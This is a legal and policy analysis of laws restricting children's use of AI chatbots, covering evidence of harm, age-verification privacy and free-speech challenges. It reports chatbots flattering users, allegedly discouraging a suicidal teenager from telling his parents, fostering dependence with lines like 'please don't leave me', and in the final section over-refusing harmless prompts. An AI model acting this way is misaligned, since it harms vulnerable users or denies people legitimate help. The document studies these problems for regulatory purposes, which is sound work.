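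In a trial with 981 participants, people who used the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People who were already struggling may have used it more.

Causal evidence is better for one feature, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. JCOTS describes an experiment that assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different groups. Those who received uncritical agreement from AI later found that human company took more effort and was less satisfying. The finding would help a state defend a limit on flattery, but the state would still have to explain why the finding applies to children.

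### The deaths alleged in lawsuits

The lawsuits allege much graver harm than the surveys can measure. The best-known cases concern the 14-year-old in *Garcia* and 16-year-old Adam Raine. Zuromski and colleagues write that Raine's chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. He used ChatGPT, so the alleged harm is not limited to companion chatbots. JCOTS also mentions a 13-year-old girl who died after using Character.AI.

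Chat logs can prove that a chatbot said something dangerous to a particular child, but not how often this happens or whether a child who died would have lived without the chatbot.

Some newer suits do not depend on proving that a chatbot caused a death. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe. To prove that, a state needs evidence of what the company claimed and what the product did, which is easier to obtain than proof of causation.

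### What children would lose

In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7 percent of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. The researchers point out that flattery may partly explain this. But many young people have few alternatives. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* describes a survey of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, in which 12 percent had used generative AI for their mental health. Of these, 65 percent said they did so because they had nobody they trusted to confide in.

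In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and students are not typical of younger teenagers, but courts should be consistent and treat these accounts as they treat individual accounts of harm.

Chatbots also give children information they may not want to ask an adult for. JCOTS cites a study in which young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and useful than those of health professionals, though these ratings do not prove the answers were accurate. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues asked chatbots about eating and body weight in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, and found supportive information but also replies that needed improvement.

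The surveys provide more evidence on how many children use chatbots for homework than on whether children learn from them. Adolescents in Bradford generally rated AI's usefulness for school subjects as low. But Nagata and colleagues found that using chatbots for learning was generally not linked to poor mental health, and was sometimes linked to better mental health. Although those studies mostly concerned university students and young adults, they still give a court a reason to treat homework help differently from emotional support.

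### Would the proposed rules work?

An age limit does little without effective checks. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used chatbots, even though most popular services set a minimum age of 13. Of the 15 AI companions that Brewster and colleagues tested, nine were for adults only, but just five of the 15 had any age verification, which could mean only asking for a birth date. A state would still need to show that an enforced limit leaves children better off and does not just move them to less careful services.

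Character.AI's 2025 decision to end open-ended chats for minors could provide some evidence. Researchers could compare its former young users with similar teenagers elsewhere, if the company shared its data. JCOTS found too little public information to judge how well such voluntary safeguards work.

A parental exception relies on parents knowing what their children do. In McBain and colleagues' survey, only 16.4 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told a trusted adult. Parents would at least learn from a compulsory consent form that their child uses a chatbot, but not that the child had gone from using it for homework to confiding in it.

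The case for **session limits** rests mainly on evidence that chatbots can become less safe during long conversations. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe replies became more common as a conversation went on, and JCOTS reports that built-in safeguards can fail during long use. This evidence supports some kind of interruption, but not any particular limit. A company might also solve the problem through a milder measure, such as making its safeguards hold up for longer.

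Reminders that a chatbot is not human may do little to reduce dependence. The Reddit users studied by Namvarpour and colleagues often felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew their companion was artificial. A reminder can still correct a child who believes a character is a licensed therapist, and it restricts expression very little.

Requiring **crisis referrals** is also an easily justified restriction, but it is uncertain whether the referrals help. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people follow them. In a small study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, nobody reported calling a crisis line after a referral, and some found the referral distressing. Text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term, but there is not enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts. A legislature could reasonably require referrals now and collect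 data on whether children use them.

### What each rule would need

The table compares what a state would have to show for each rule with the evidence available so far.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all chatbots | General-purpose chatbots endanger children broadly, and milder rules would fail | Serious failures in some conversations, but mostly good replies in simulated crises; no proof of broad harm |
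| Ban on companion chatbots | The danger extends across the products covered, and safeguards would not remove it | Poor average results in simulated crises; accounts of dependence; no proof that safeguards would fail |
| Age limit parents can lift | Unsupervised use is risky, and parents can judge the risk | Reports of harm, but most young people keep emotional use from adults |
| Session limit | Long sessions add to the danger, and the chosen limit reduces it | Replies can become less safe over time; no support for a particular number of minutes |
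| Limits on features | The particular feature contributes to harm | An experiment on uncritical agreement; weaker evidence on other features |
| Duty to prevent encouragement of self-harm | Chatbots do it and companies can reduce it | Tests, teenagers' reports and lawsuits; large differences between products |
| Reminders and crisis referrals | They help enough to justify a small burden | Doubtful effect on dependence; unknown use of referrals by children |

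The evidence on companion chatbots would carry more weight in France than in the United States. In France, product tests could support a list of dangerous companions, but they would offer less support for banning the whole category, because Brewster and colleagues rated 10 of the companions' 45 replies as appropriate. In an American court applying strict scrutiny, such tests would prove what the chatbots say but not that the chatbots cause harm. The state would also have to explain why it banned companions but left children free to use ChatGPT, which many children already treat as a companion.

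## Can age be checked without violating privacy?

A service can check a user's age without learning who the user is, and French law already requires pornography sites to offer such a check. France's social media ban failed on privacy grounds because it contained no rules for age checks, not because every age check is unconstitutional. Age checks are harder to justify for chatbot services, which often hold a great deal of information about their users.

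### What the French statute left out

The Constitutional Council derived the right to privacy from Article 2 of the 1789 Declaration (paragraph 19). It reasoned that banning under-15s from a service means that everyone, including adults, must prove their age to enter (paragraph 20). It found that parliament had not set "les conditions et les limites" (the conditions and limits) of that proof, so the law lacked the necessary legal safeguards (paragraph 21).

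The Council did not approve or reject any method of checking age, since the law did not mention one. The deputies had complained that the law did not regulate the processing of sensitive data, identify who was responsible for the checks or specify the technical methods. The Council did not adopt this list, but the list is a reasonable guide to what a new law should cover. EU data-protection law already required social networks to collect only the data they needed, and the Council evidently did not consider that enough.

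A statute can probably leave the technical details to a regulator. A 2024 law required Arcom to publish a standard for age checks on pornography sites, covering reliability and users' privacy. Arcom had to consult the CNIL, the data-protection authority, and could demand independent audits. In June 2025 the Conseil d'Etat refused to refer a constitutional challenge to these rules. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it found the objection to making sites follow Arcom's standard neither new nor serious. But that decision came before the Council's 2026 ruling and concerned material that minors have no right to see.

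The French government reportedly wants a revised social media law in place by spring 2027, according to Reed Smith's *French Constitutional Council strikes down under-15 social media ban*.

### Who learns what

A company that checks age with an identity document usually asks the user to photograph a passport or identity card and then their own face. Software reads the date of birth and compares the two faces to stop a child from using a parent's card. The company learns the user's name, exact age and appearance. If it also runs the chatbot, it can link the user's legal name to every conversation.

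**Face estimation** uses software to estimate a user's age from a camera image, without requiring a name. The company can then delete the image. Facial recognition, by contrast, matches a face to a known person. The distinction may matter in France, where the Conseil d'Etat wanted age checks for the proposed parental permission system to exclude facial recognition. It did not explain whether this would also exclude age estimation.

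A chatbot provider can also **infer age from conversations**. Software looks for signs of age in what users write, such as a mention of a teacher, or in when they write it. OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals that include when people use the service and the age they gave. Adults the system mistakes for minors can correct this with a selfie or an identity document.

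An **age credential** is a digital statement that its holder is above a certain age. An organisation that already knows the user's date of birth, such as a bank or a public authority, signs the statement and sends it to the user's phone. The phone sends it to the chatbot, which checks the signature. The chatbot receives confirmation that the user is over 15, for example, but not the user's name or date of birth.

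| Method | What the checker learns | What the chatbot provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Name, date of birth, face | Everything, if it runs the check itself; otherwise only the result |
| Face estimation | Face and estimated age | Only the result, if another company runs the check |
| Inference from conversations | The provider is the checker | An estimated age, drawn from what the user wrote and did |
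| Age credential | The issuer already knows the user, and need not learn which service the user visits | That the user is above the limit |

A phone's operating system can also supply the age information, as California's SB 1119 allows. Pornhub wants a similar approach in France, and in August it asked the French regulator Arcom to make device makers such as Apple, Google and Microsoft responsible for checking ages (Leduc, 2026, *Vérification d'âge sur Internet*). Users would then prove their age once instead of at every site. But a few large companies would hold age data on nearly everyone, and a law could easily extend the checks to harmless apps, as the blocked Texas app-store law did.

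### France's standard for pornography sites

France's standard, Arcom's *Deliberation No 2024-20 of 9 October 2024* (2024), requires every covered site to offer at least one age check with "double anonymity", meaning that the site does not learn who the user is and the checker does not learn which site the user is visiting. For example, a user might get a proof of age from a bank and present it to the site through an app. The bank knows who the customer is but not why they want the proof, and the site learns only that the user is an adult.

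The site must also be unable to recognise returning visitors from their proofs of age, or to tell which company issued a proof. Otherwise it could gradually build a profile of a visitor without knowing their name. Arcom admits that the system is not anonymous under data-protection law, because the issuer still knows who its customer is.

Sites may offer less private checks as well, if they clearly label the level of privacy. Some rules apply to every check:

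- The checker must be legally and technically independent of the site.
- The site may not collect the user's identity, age or date of birth through the check.
- The checker may not keep the user's personal data if the check produces no reusable proof, and should not ask for official identity documents in that case.
- Users must be able to contest a mistake with the checker, so that they need not identify themselves to the site.

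The double-anonymity option must offer at least two ways to obtain proof of age, such as an identity document and face estimation, and be available to at least 80 percent of adults living in France. A site can therefore leave up to a fifth of adults with only the less private checks.

A chatbot law with an age limit of 15 would also be difficult to apply because the people who most need to prove they are old enough would be 15- to 17-year-olds, who are less likely than adults to have their own bank account or identity document. A standard that measures coverage only among adults would not reveal this problem. A legislature could ask schools or public authorities to issue the proofs, but those institutions would need a secure way to do so.

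The standard also calls for a new check at every visit, and a visit ends after at most an hour of inactivity. Sites may not store the proof in a user's account. These rules stop a child from using a parent's open session, but they would be tiresome for someone who uses a chatbot ten times a day. A reusable proof on the user's own phone would reduce the effort, and the standard allows one if the user confirms it with a second authentication step.

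### The EU's age verification app

The European Commission published the design of an age verification app in July 2025, and France was among the first five countries to test it. The user first proves their age to an issuer, for instance with a national electronic identity. The issuer then sends the app a set of proofs that the user is over 18. The app shows a different proof at each check, so two sites cannot compare proofs to find out that they have the same visitor. National authorities can adapt the app to other age limits.

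Even with single-use proofs, an issuer that kept copies could work with a site to match a proof to a person. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this by letting the phone show mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential. The Commission planned to add this method to the app, and Arcom lists it as good practice but does not require it.

Such an app affects the necessity test. If a proof that shows only whether a user meets an age threshold would work as well, a legislature will struggle to justify making everyone send a passport to a chatbot company. But this argument depends on whether people can obtain the proof, and an app that requires a recent phone and an electronic identity is not yet an equally effective alternative for people who lack either.

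### The court cases over the French rules

Pornography companies have challenged the French checks mostly under EU law. In February 2025 two ministers extended the rules to certain sites based in other EU countries. A Paris judge suspended the ministers' order at the request of xHamster's owner, but the Conseil d'Etat reinstated it in July, according to its *Pornographic websites*. The company had argued that the order would violate adult users' privacy and freedom of expression. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Conseil d'Etat replied that the rules still let the site show pornography to adults and only required it to check ages by methods that met Arcom's standard.

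According to a ruling of the Tribunal administratif de Paris, the city's administrative court, a challenger argued that the standard for age checks was unsuitable because users could evade it with a VPN, a service that can make them appear to be in another country. The challenger also called the checks unnecessary, and disproportionate given the risks to privacy and cybersecurity. Evasion alone should not make the rules unsuitable, but it reduces the benefit that a judge weighs against the loss of privacy.

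On 22 May 2026 the Paris court rejected a challenge by Aylo, which owns Pornhub, YouPorn and Redtube. Musset (2026), in *Coup dur pour Pornhub*, calls the ruling an important victory for the French authorities. Three weeks later the EU Court ruled on an earlier version of the French system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a member state may require a site based elsewhere in the EU to check ages, but only under certain conditions. Except in urgent cases, the state must first ask the site's home country to act, then notify that country and the European Commission of its own plans.

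The EU Court found that the French measures appeared proportionate, but left the Conseil d'Etat to decide whether they met all the conditions. Sousa (2026) explains in *CJEU* that a state must address individual decisions to identified operators instead of imposing a general duty on every provider based in another member state. A French statute alone therefore probably could not require age checks from every chatbot company based in Ireland. France would have to show that a particular chatbot endangered children and then follow the procedure for that company.

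Arcom has meanwhile continued to enforce the rules, targeting another 31 sites on 29 July 2026 and bringing the total to 66 (Boero, 2026, *Sites pornographiques*). In July 2025, the Conseil d'Etat listed a direct challenge to Arcom's standard among its pending cases.

### What the EU Court allowed in copyright cases

In April 2024, the EU Court ruled on how far the state may go in identifying internet users. The case concerned HADOPI, the French copyright agency, which sent warnings to people whose internet addresses copyright holders had reported. To identify them, it asked internet providers for the name behind each address. Four associations had asked the French courts to annul the decree behind this practice, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*.

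The Court held in this case, C-470/21, that the agency could obtain the names if the law contained strict safeguards. Internet providers must store names, internet addresses and records of people's activity for no longer than strictly necessary, and in "genuinely watertight separation" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) so that no one can combine them into a detailed profile. Officials may use a name only to identify a suspect and may not trace the person's other online activity. An independent body must regularly check the system.

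When the agency is about to link a repeat suspect's name to the works that person has shared, and the case may go to prosecutors, a court or an independent authority must review the request first. The Court required this because by then the agency may know enough about the person's tastes to draw conclusions about their private life. Software alone may not do this review. The Court did not require a judge to approve every request.

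La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) criticises the ruling for allowing mass automated access to identity data for petty purposes and without prior review. This criticism is accurate for the first warnings but not for the later stage. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* doubts that internet providers' current practices meet the Court's conditions. If they don't, people may have less protection in practice than the judgment requires.

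An age-check law could adopt the same safeguards: separate storage, a single permitted use, short retention and outside inspection. However, copyright enforcement begins with a suspected offence and the agency needs a name to send the warning, whereas an age check applies to everyone and the chatbot company does not need a name. The ruling therefore supports a system that keeps identity separate from activity, but it is a weak precedent for making every chatbot user identify themselves to the provider.

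### How often face estimation fails

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from faces on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy depends on the software, the quality of the image, and the person's age, sex and region of birth. In an August 2025 update, one product misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by an average of 2.8 years in arrest photographs and 10.5 years in visa photographs. The tests do not cover disguises or make-up, which children might use to look older.

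NIST also measures how many children would pass a check, which an average error does not show. It reports the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom the software takes for people over 25. Shops use this kind of margin when they ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are over 18. In the first results, in 2024, the rate ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 percent across products (Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*). By May 2026 the lowest rate had fallen to 1.7 percent (Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

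Software is much less reliable at distinguishing between children of similar ages. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that, in October 2024 results, one of the leading products correctly placed 57 percent of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age group and wrongly placed 8.3 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds in it.

Suppose a law bars children under 15 from using a chatbot, and 1 million of its 10 million users are under 15. If an age check wrongly flags 3 percent of the 9 million older users, 270,000 people must show more proof of age. If 8 percent of the children pass, the check stops 920,000 of them and lets 80,000 through. Nearly a quarter of the people it flagged would be old enough to use the chatbot.

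Measured rates change the number of children who pass:

| Share of children who pass | Where the rate comes from | Children who pass, out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Assumption in the example | 80,000 |
| 8.3% | 8- to 12-year-olds taken for 13 to 16, leading product, 2024 | 83,000 |
| 35.3% | 14- to 17-year-olds taken for over 25, worst product, 2024 | 353,000 |
| 1.7% | 14- to 17-year-olds taken for over 25, best product, 2026 | 17,000 |

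None of these tests used an age limit of 15, so the results are only approximate. The low figure of 17,000 also depends on a wide safety margin. With a similar margin of seven years, a chatbot with a limit of 15 would require more proof of age from everyone who looked under 22. If 2 million of its users were aged 15 to 21, most of them would have to provide that proof, which is far more than 270,000. A government that cites the low error rate for children must also count these people.

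Arcom requires sites that use age estimation to exclude the risk of mistaking a minor for an adult. Even the best result in the NIST test included some of these errors, so a site would need an even wider margin or a different method. Arcom's standard also expects a check to work equally well for all groups, which is difficult when accuracy varies with sex and region of birth.

A court can tolerate more age-check errors under a law that only changes certain features than under a ban, because each error does less harm. A 30-year-old wrongly flagged as a minor would lose the chatbot under a ban until they provided more proof, but under the narrower law they might temporarily lose romantic role-play or have a shorter session.

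### A breach of age-check data

People who contest a wrong age-check result may have to hand over the most sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an attacker had accessed data held by a customer-service contractor. Discord said the breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals about users' ages.

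The 270,000 people wrongly flagged in the example above would be in the same position as those Discord users, so a law that allows face estimation because it needs no documents should also regulate the appeal. Discord's users would have lost less if the contractor had deleted each document after reading the date of birth, or if they could have shown an age credential instead.

### Intimate logs

Pornography sites can often admit visitors who have no account, but many chatbot users have accounts, and their provider may already hold an email address, a payment record and months of conversations. Double anonymity would prevent the bank that issued the proof of age from learning which chatbot the user visited, but it could not make the user anonymous to a provider that already knew who they were. It would still prevent the provider from adding a verified legal name and an official photograph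 to those records.

Conversations can reveal age without any formal check. A user who mentions having a history test and says their mother confiscates phones is probably a child. The best argument for using these clues is that most adults would never have to show a document. The clues could also reveal a child using a parent's account, which a check at registration cannot do.

To estimate age from conversations, a provider would have to analyse what everyone writes, including adults who discuss an illness, an affair or their political views. EU data-protection law gives extra protection to information about health, sex life and politics, and requires companies to have a specific purpose for using personal data. Users who confide in a chatbot may not expect the provider to use what they wrote to estimate their age.

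The method also misjudges some users' ages. A father who asks for help with his daughter's fractions may look like a schoolchild, and so may an adult learning to write in a new language. A 14-year-old who writes formal essays may pass for an adult. NIST's tests of facial age estimation don't measure this method's error rates, so a government that relied on it would need separate tests with users whose ages were known.

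Age inference also works better when the provider keeps more data. Six months of questions may reveal a user's year in school, which is hard to infer from a single question about photosynthesis. Keeping that data conflicts with rules that limit a chatbot's memory or require providers to delete conversations quickly. A legislature that wants both age checks and these limits would have to accept less accurate inference or rely on another method.

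Once a provider knows which users are children, it could use that knowledge to protect them, but also to advertise to them or design features that keep them talking. A statute would have to forbid these other uses. The C-470/21 ruling is a good model because it limits what officials may do with a name after lawfully obtaining it.

A legislature can avoid much of the privacy problem by making age checks unnecessary for the ordinary service, as SB 1119 does for companies that give every user the children's protections. If a law required checks only for features such as sexual role-play, an adult could ask about a medical symptom without proving their age. A total ban on under-15s, however, would require the provider to check every user before answering a first question.

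## Can a law dictate what a chatbot says to a child?

A legislature that lets children use chatbots can still regulate the conversation by forbidding some replies, requiring others, or changing how the service works. In the United States, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a ban on replies with a certain message and to a duty to deliver the state's own message. They may apply only intermediate scrutiny to a duty about how the service works, or no free-speech review at all if the feature expresses nothing.

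European judges apply the same proportionality review to all three kinds of duty, so they have less reason to argue about how to classify a duty. They weigh how much the child or the provider loses, and a rule that removes information normally needs stronger reasons than one that adds a true sentence. But added words can also violate free expression, as the warning label on the Lithuanian fairy tales did.

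| Duty | What it regulates | Review in the United States | Main question in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual content for minors | Content | Lenient for material that is obscene for minors, strict beyond it | Does the definition spare sex education? |
| No encouragement of self-harm | Content | Strict | Can a provider tell encouragement from discussion? |
| Crisis referral | Compelled speech | Strict, unless it counts as a factual commercial disclosure | How closely must the provider scan messages? |
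| Reminder that the chatbot is a machine | Compelled speech | The same, with a better case for the lenient test | How often is a reminder useful? |
| Session limit | Design | Disputed | What supports this number of minutes? |
| No features that foster dependence | Design or content, depending on the feature | Intermediate or strict | Has the state established each feature's risk? |
| Alerts to parents | Compelled disclosure of what a child wrote | Largely untested | Does safety justify the loss of privacy? |

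### Sexual content

American states have been able to keep some sexual material from minors since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). Roughly, the material must appeal to a sexual interest, be patently offensive for minors and have no serious value for them. Explicit role-play with a 13-year-old fits this category, but an explanation of contraception does not. A chaste declaration of love also falls outside it, so a ban on romantic replies would have to survive strict scrutiny.

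The choice of verb can also make a ban too broad. New Hampshire's law, as the ABA Journal quotes it, applies to a chatbot that acts to "facilitate, encourage, offer [or] solicit" sexually explicit conduct, drug or alcohol use, self-harm or violence. A provider can recognise soliciting fairly easily, but "facilitate" is much broader, and a prosecutor could apply it to instructions for using a condom. In Europe, a ban that covered sober answers about same-sex relationships would probably lack a legitimate aim.

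### Encouraging self-harm

Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025 tried to avoid the problem of regulating content by regulating effects instead. It prohibited social media platforms from using any design, algorithm or feature that they knew, or should have known, would cause a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. A second provision set fines of up to $10,000 for knowingly and wilfully connecting a child under 16 with content promoting self-harm, if the child then died by suicide or was seriously injured in an attempt.

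In *NetChoice v. Griffin* (December 2025), Judge Timothy Brooks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas suspended enforcement of the Act against NetChoice's members. The state argued that the law depended on results, not content. Brooks replied with the example of a user who searches YouTube for how to tie a noose. YouTube recommends videos based on earlier searches, and to avoid liability it would have to treat this search differently from a search for cat videos. The only reason to do so would be the videos' subject, so Brooks applied strict scrutiny to every part of the law except the addiction rule.

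The state failed that test for several reasons. A platform could be liable if one susceptible user reacted badly to material that was harmless to almost everyone else. Arkansas already had a criminal law against encouraging another person's suicide, and its lawyers did not explain why enforcing that law would work less well. The Act also did not cover other media, so Netflix could show *13 Reasons Why*, a drama that depicts a suicide, while YouTube risked liability for clips from it.

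A chatbot law could answer some of these objections. A chatbot that urges a child to die is replying to one person who has just described their state of mind, so a ban on such replies need not change what anyone else reads. Existing criminal law is also a poor substitute, because it punishes people who encourage suicide, and a chatbot's reply may have no human author. But encouragement may be protected speech. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the state could punish assisting a suicide but not merely encouraging or advising it. A ban on urging a particular child to act, or on supplying a method, would therefore be legally safer than a ban on "promoting" self-harm.

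France's criminal code already punishes provoking another person's suicide, more severely when the victim is under 15, so a French chatbot law could extend an accepted limit on speech. The law would still need to distinguish provoking suicide from discussing it frankly, since a child who says they want to die may need the chatbot to talk about it.

### Warnings, reminders and crisis referrals

A 2024 Colorado law required social media platforms to tell minors how social media affects their developing brains and their health. A platform could design its own notice under state standards, or show a pop-up after an hour's use in a day and between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The pop-up had to reappear at least every 30 minutes. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation, and each user counted as a separate violation.

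In *NetChoice v. Weiser*, Martínez (2025) suspended Colorado's notice requirement in November 2025, before it took effect. The state had relied on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* explains that *Zauderer* lets a government require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising to prevent deception. Martínez found that the Colorado notices were not commercial speech, because they advertised nothing, did not concern a particular product, and the platforms had no economic reason to display them. The notices also made companies take a position on a question of scientific and political concern.

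Under strict scrutiny, the state had to show that no milder measure would work. Judge Martínez pointed out that Colorado could inform children itself, as it already did through a collection of teaching materials, or encourage companies to post notices voluntarily. The state's lawyers answered that a school lesson cannot replace a warning at the moment of use. They offered no evidence of this difference, and the judge was not persuaded that it was large enough.

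Colorado has appealed, with support from Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia (Purser and Middleton, in *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah, 42 Other States*). NetChoice has meanwhile challenged similar laws elsewhere:

- In **New York**, it sued on 13 November 2026 over warnings that the state would write itself (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*). According to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, it relies on the Colorado ruling.
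- In **California**, it argues that the state's warning law, AB 56, would force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).
- In **Minnesota**, it is contesting a mental health warning at the login page (Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*). It also objects that the law exempts television networks and gaming platforms, as Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported.

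A **reminder that the chatbot is a machine** is easier to defend than these warnings because it is true, undisputed, and about the product itself. It also corrects a child who mistakes a character for a real therapist. A judge could still hold that the reminder is not commercial speech, because it is not an advertisement and the chatbot company gains nothing from it. Even then, the state would have a better answer than Colorado had, because teaching children in school that chatbots exist does not tell them whether the "therapist" in a particular conversation is human.

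That reasoning supports requiring a notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever a child asks. It gives less support to requiring a tenth reminder in the same day, which interrupts a conversation without telling the child anything new. FIRE criticises New York's reminder rule and compares the state's chatbot legislation to similar attempts in California, Utah, Arkansas, Florida and Texas.

**Crisis referrals** are harder to classify. A helpline's number is a fact, but the duty to give it depends on what the user has written, so the provider must scan messages for signs of danger. YouTube already shows a crisis line when somebody searches for how to tie a noose, and a challenger could use Martínez's reasoning to present such voluntary measures as a milder alternative to a legal duty. The state could answer that many companion chatbots still fail to refer teenagers to help in simulated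 crises. It would have more trouble defending a New York bill that, according to FIRE, would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after any sign of possible self-harm, because this would end the conversation just when the child had asked for help.

European law allows compulsory information more readily. The European Court of Human Rights has left open whether Article 10 includes a general right not to speak, and the EU Court of Justice upheld large health warnings on cigarette packs in 2016. The AI Act already requires that users be told they are dealing with a machine. A compulsory warning that chatbots damage a child's brain would be harder to defend in court, because research has not established that they do.

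### Session limits and features that foster dependence

Two American judges have ruled differently on daily time limits. The Virginia judge who blocked a one-hour limit on social media objected that, once the hour was up, children could reach protected speech only if a parent overrode a "government-imposed default limit" (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media*). California's SB 976 also sets a default limit of one hour a day, but only on feeds that a platform personalises with a minor's data. In August 2026, Davila refused to suspend this limit or the law's restrictions on such feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

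The difference is that a child in California can still see posts after an hour, in an order that does not depend on the child's data, whereas Virginia's limit applied to the whole platform. A chatbot session limit is closer to Virginia's rule because it leaves no other version of the conversation. A ten-minute break would restrict less than a daily cap and would fit the evidence that safeguards weaken during long conversations. In either case, a government in France would have to document the number of minutes it chose.

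Rules against dependence need to be judged one feature at a time. Brooks thought that Arkansas could probably ban infinite scrolling and autoplay videos, because users would still have easy access to the same material. A companion chatbot that starts a new scene whenever the user falls silent works in a similar way, and a law could require it to wait. Brooks was more doubtful about restricting notifications, which are probably speech, and "likes", which come from other users. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), which left most of SB 976 in force and blocked only the provision on displaying like counts.

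With companion chatbots, however, much of the user's attachment comes from what the chatbot says. When a character says "please don't leave me", the message itself discourages the user from logging off, so a ban on that sentence is a content duty even if the statute calls it a design rule. A limit on flattery is also a content duty, because it governs when a chatbot may agree with the user. The state may have good reasons for both rules, but it would have to defend them as restrictions on content.

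Arkansas's addiction provision failed even intermediate scrutiny because it would have denied an algorithm to all users, including adults, if it caused addiction in any one of them. A chatbot law limited to minors would not restrict adults, but it could still deny a feature to all minors because it addicted one. Turning the feature off by default and letting users opt in could reduce that problem, since Judge Brooks considered an opt-in less burdensome than a ban.

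### Clear rules and single bad replies

The Arkansas law's main provision was also too vague. Brooks compared it to a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for groups on the pavement to annoy passers-by. People differ in what annoys them, so the ordinance gave no standard to follow. Similarly, a platform could not know which user would develop an eating disorder after seeing which post. The words "should have known" did not solve this, because a jury would decide afterwards what the platform ought to have foreseen. The second provision was probably clear enough, since it named the forbidden material and applied only if the platform acted knowingly and wilfully.

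A chatbot statute that forbids "harmful" or "manipulative" replies would repeat the first mistake, and California's reference to "excessive" praise might too. A ban on claiming to be human is much clearer. France's Constitutional Council applied a similar requirement to criminal law in 2012, when it struck down the offence of sexual harassment. Parliament's aim was plainly legitimate, but it had not defined the elements of the offence precisely enough.

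A law that requires proof of knowledge is hard to apply to chatbots, because nobody at the company knows about a particular reply before it appears. A prosecutor could show at most that the company knew its model tended to produce such replies and released it anyway. A duty to take reasonable measures is easier to enforce, but it leaves the provider less certain about which measures are enough.

The hardest rule to comply with is one that makes providers liable for every unlawful reply. If a chatbot sends minors 10 million replies a day and 99.99 percent of them are lawful, its provider still breaks the law 1,000 times a day, however carefully it tested the chatbot.

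xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has raised this issue in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. Since August 2026 the law has barred website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part missing from the original photograph of an identifiable person (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Penalties can reach $500,000. By xAI's calculation, a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*.

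The company accepts that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and sharing nude images of others without consent. But it argues in its complaint, quoted by MPR News (2026), that the law also bans satire, art and science, and it includes pictures of a scantily dressed Donald Trump and Elon Musk as examples. According to Fortune (2026), it also objects that the term "intimate part" covers areas of the body that people routinely show in public.

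In a July 2026 post on the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick contrasts the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's Supreme Court upheld under strict scrutiny in 2020. The older law defined the images precisely, applied only to intentional sharing without consent, and had seven exemptions, including for journalism, medicine and research. Masnick also points out that the new ban is not limited to images of children. A ban on sexual images of minors would have been much easier to defend.

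No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's ban on AI nudification is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)). He called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the ban during the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so other states can learn little from it (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). By then xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026)).

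### How often chatbots refuse harmless questions

A chatbot usually over-blocks by refusing to answer, and researchers can measure refusals. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright and partly refused another 22 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6 percent. Both models had safety training, so the gap shows that companies can reduce false refusals a good deal without giving up safeguards.

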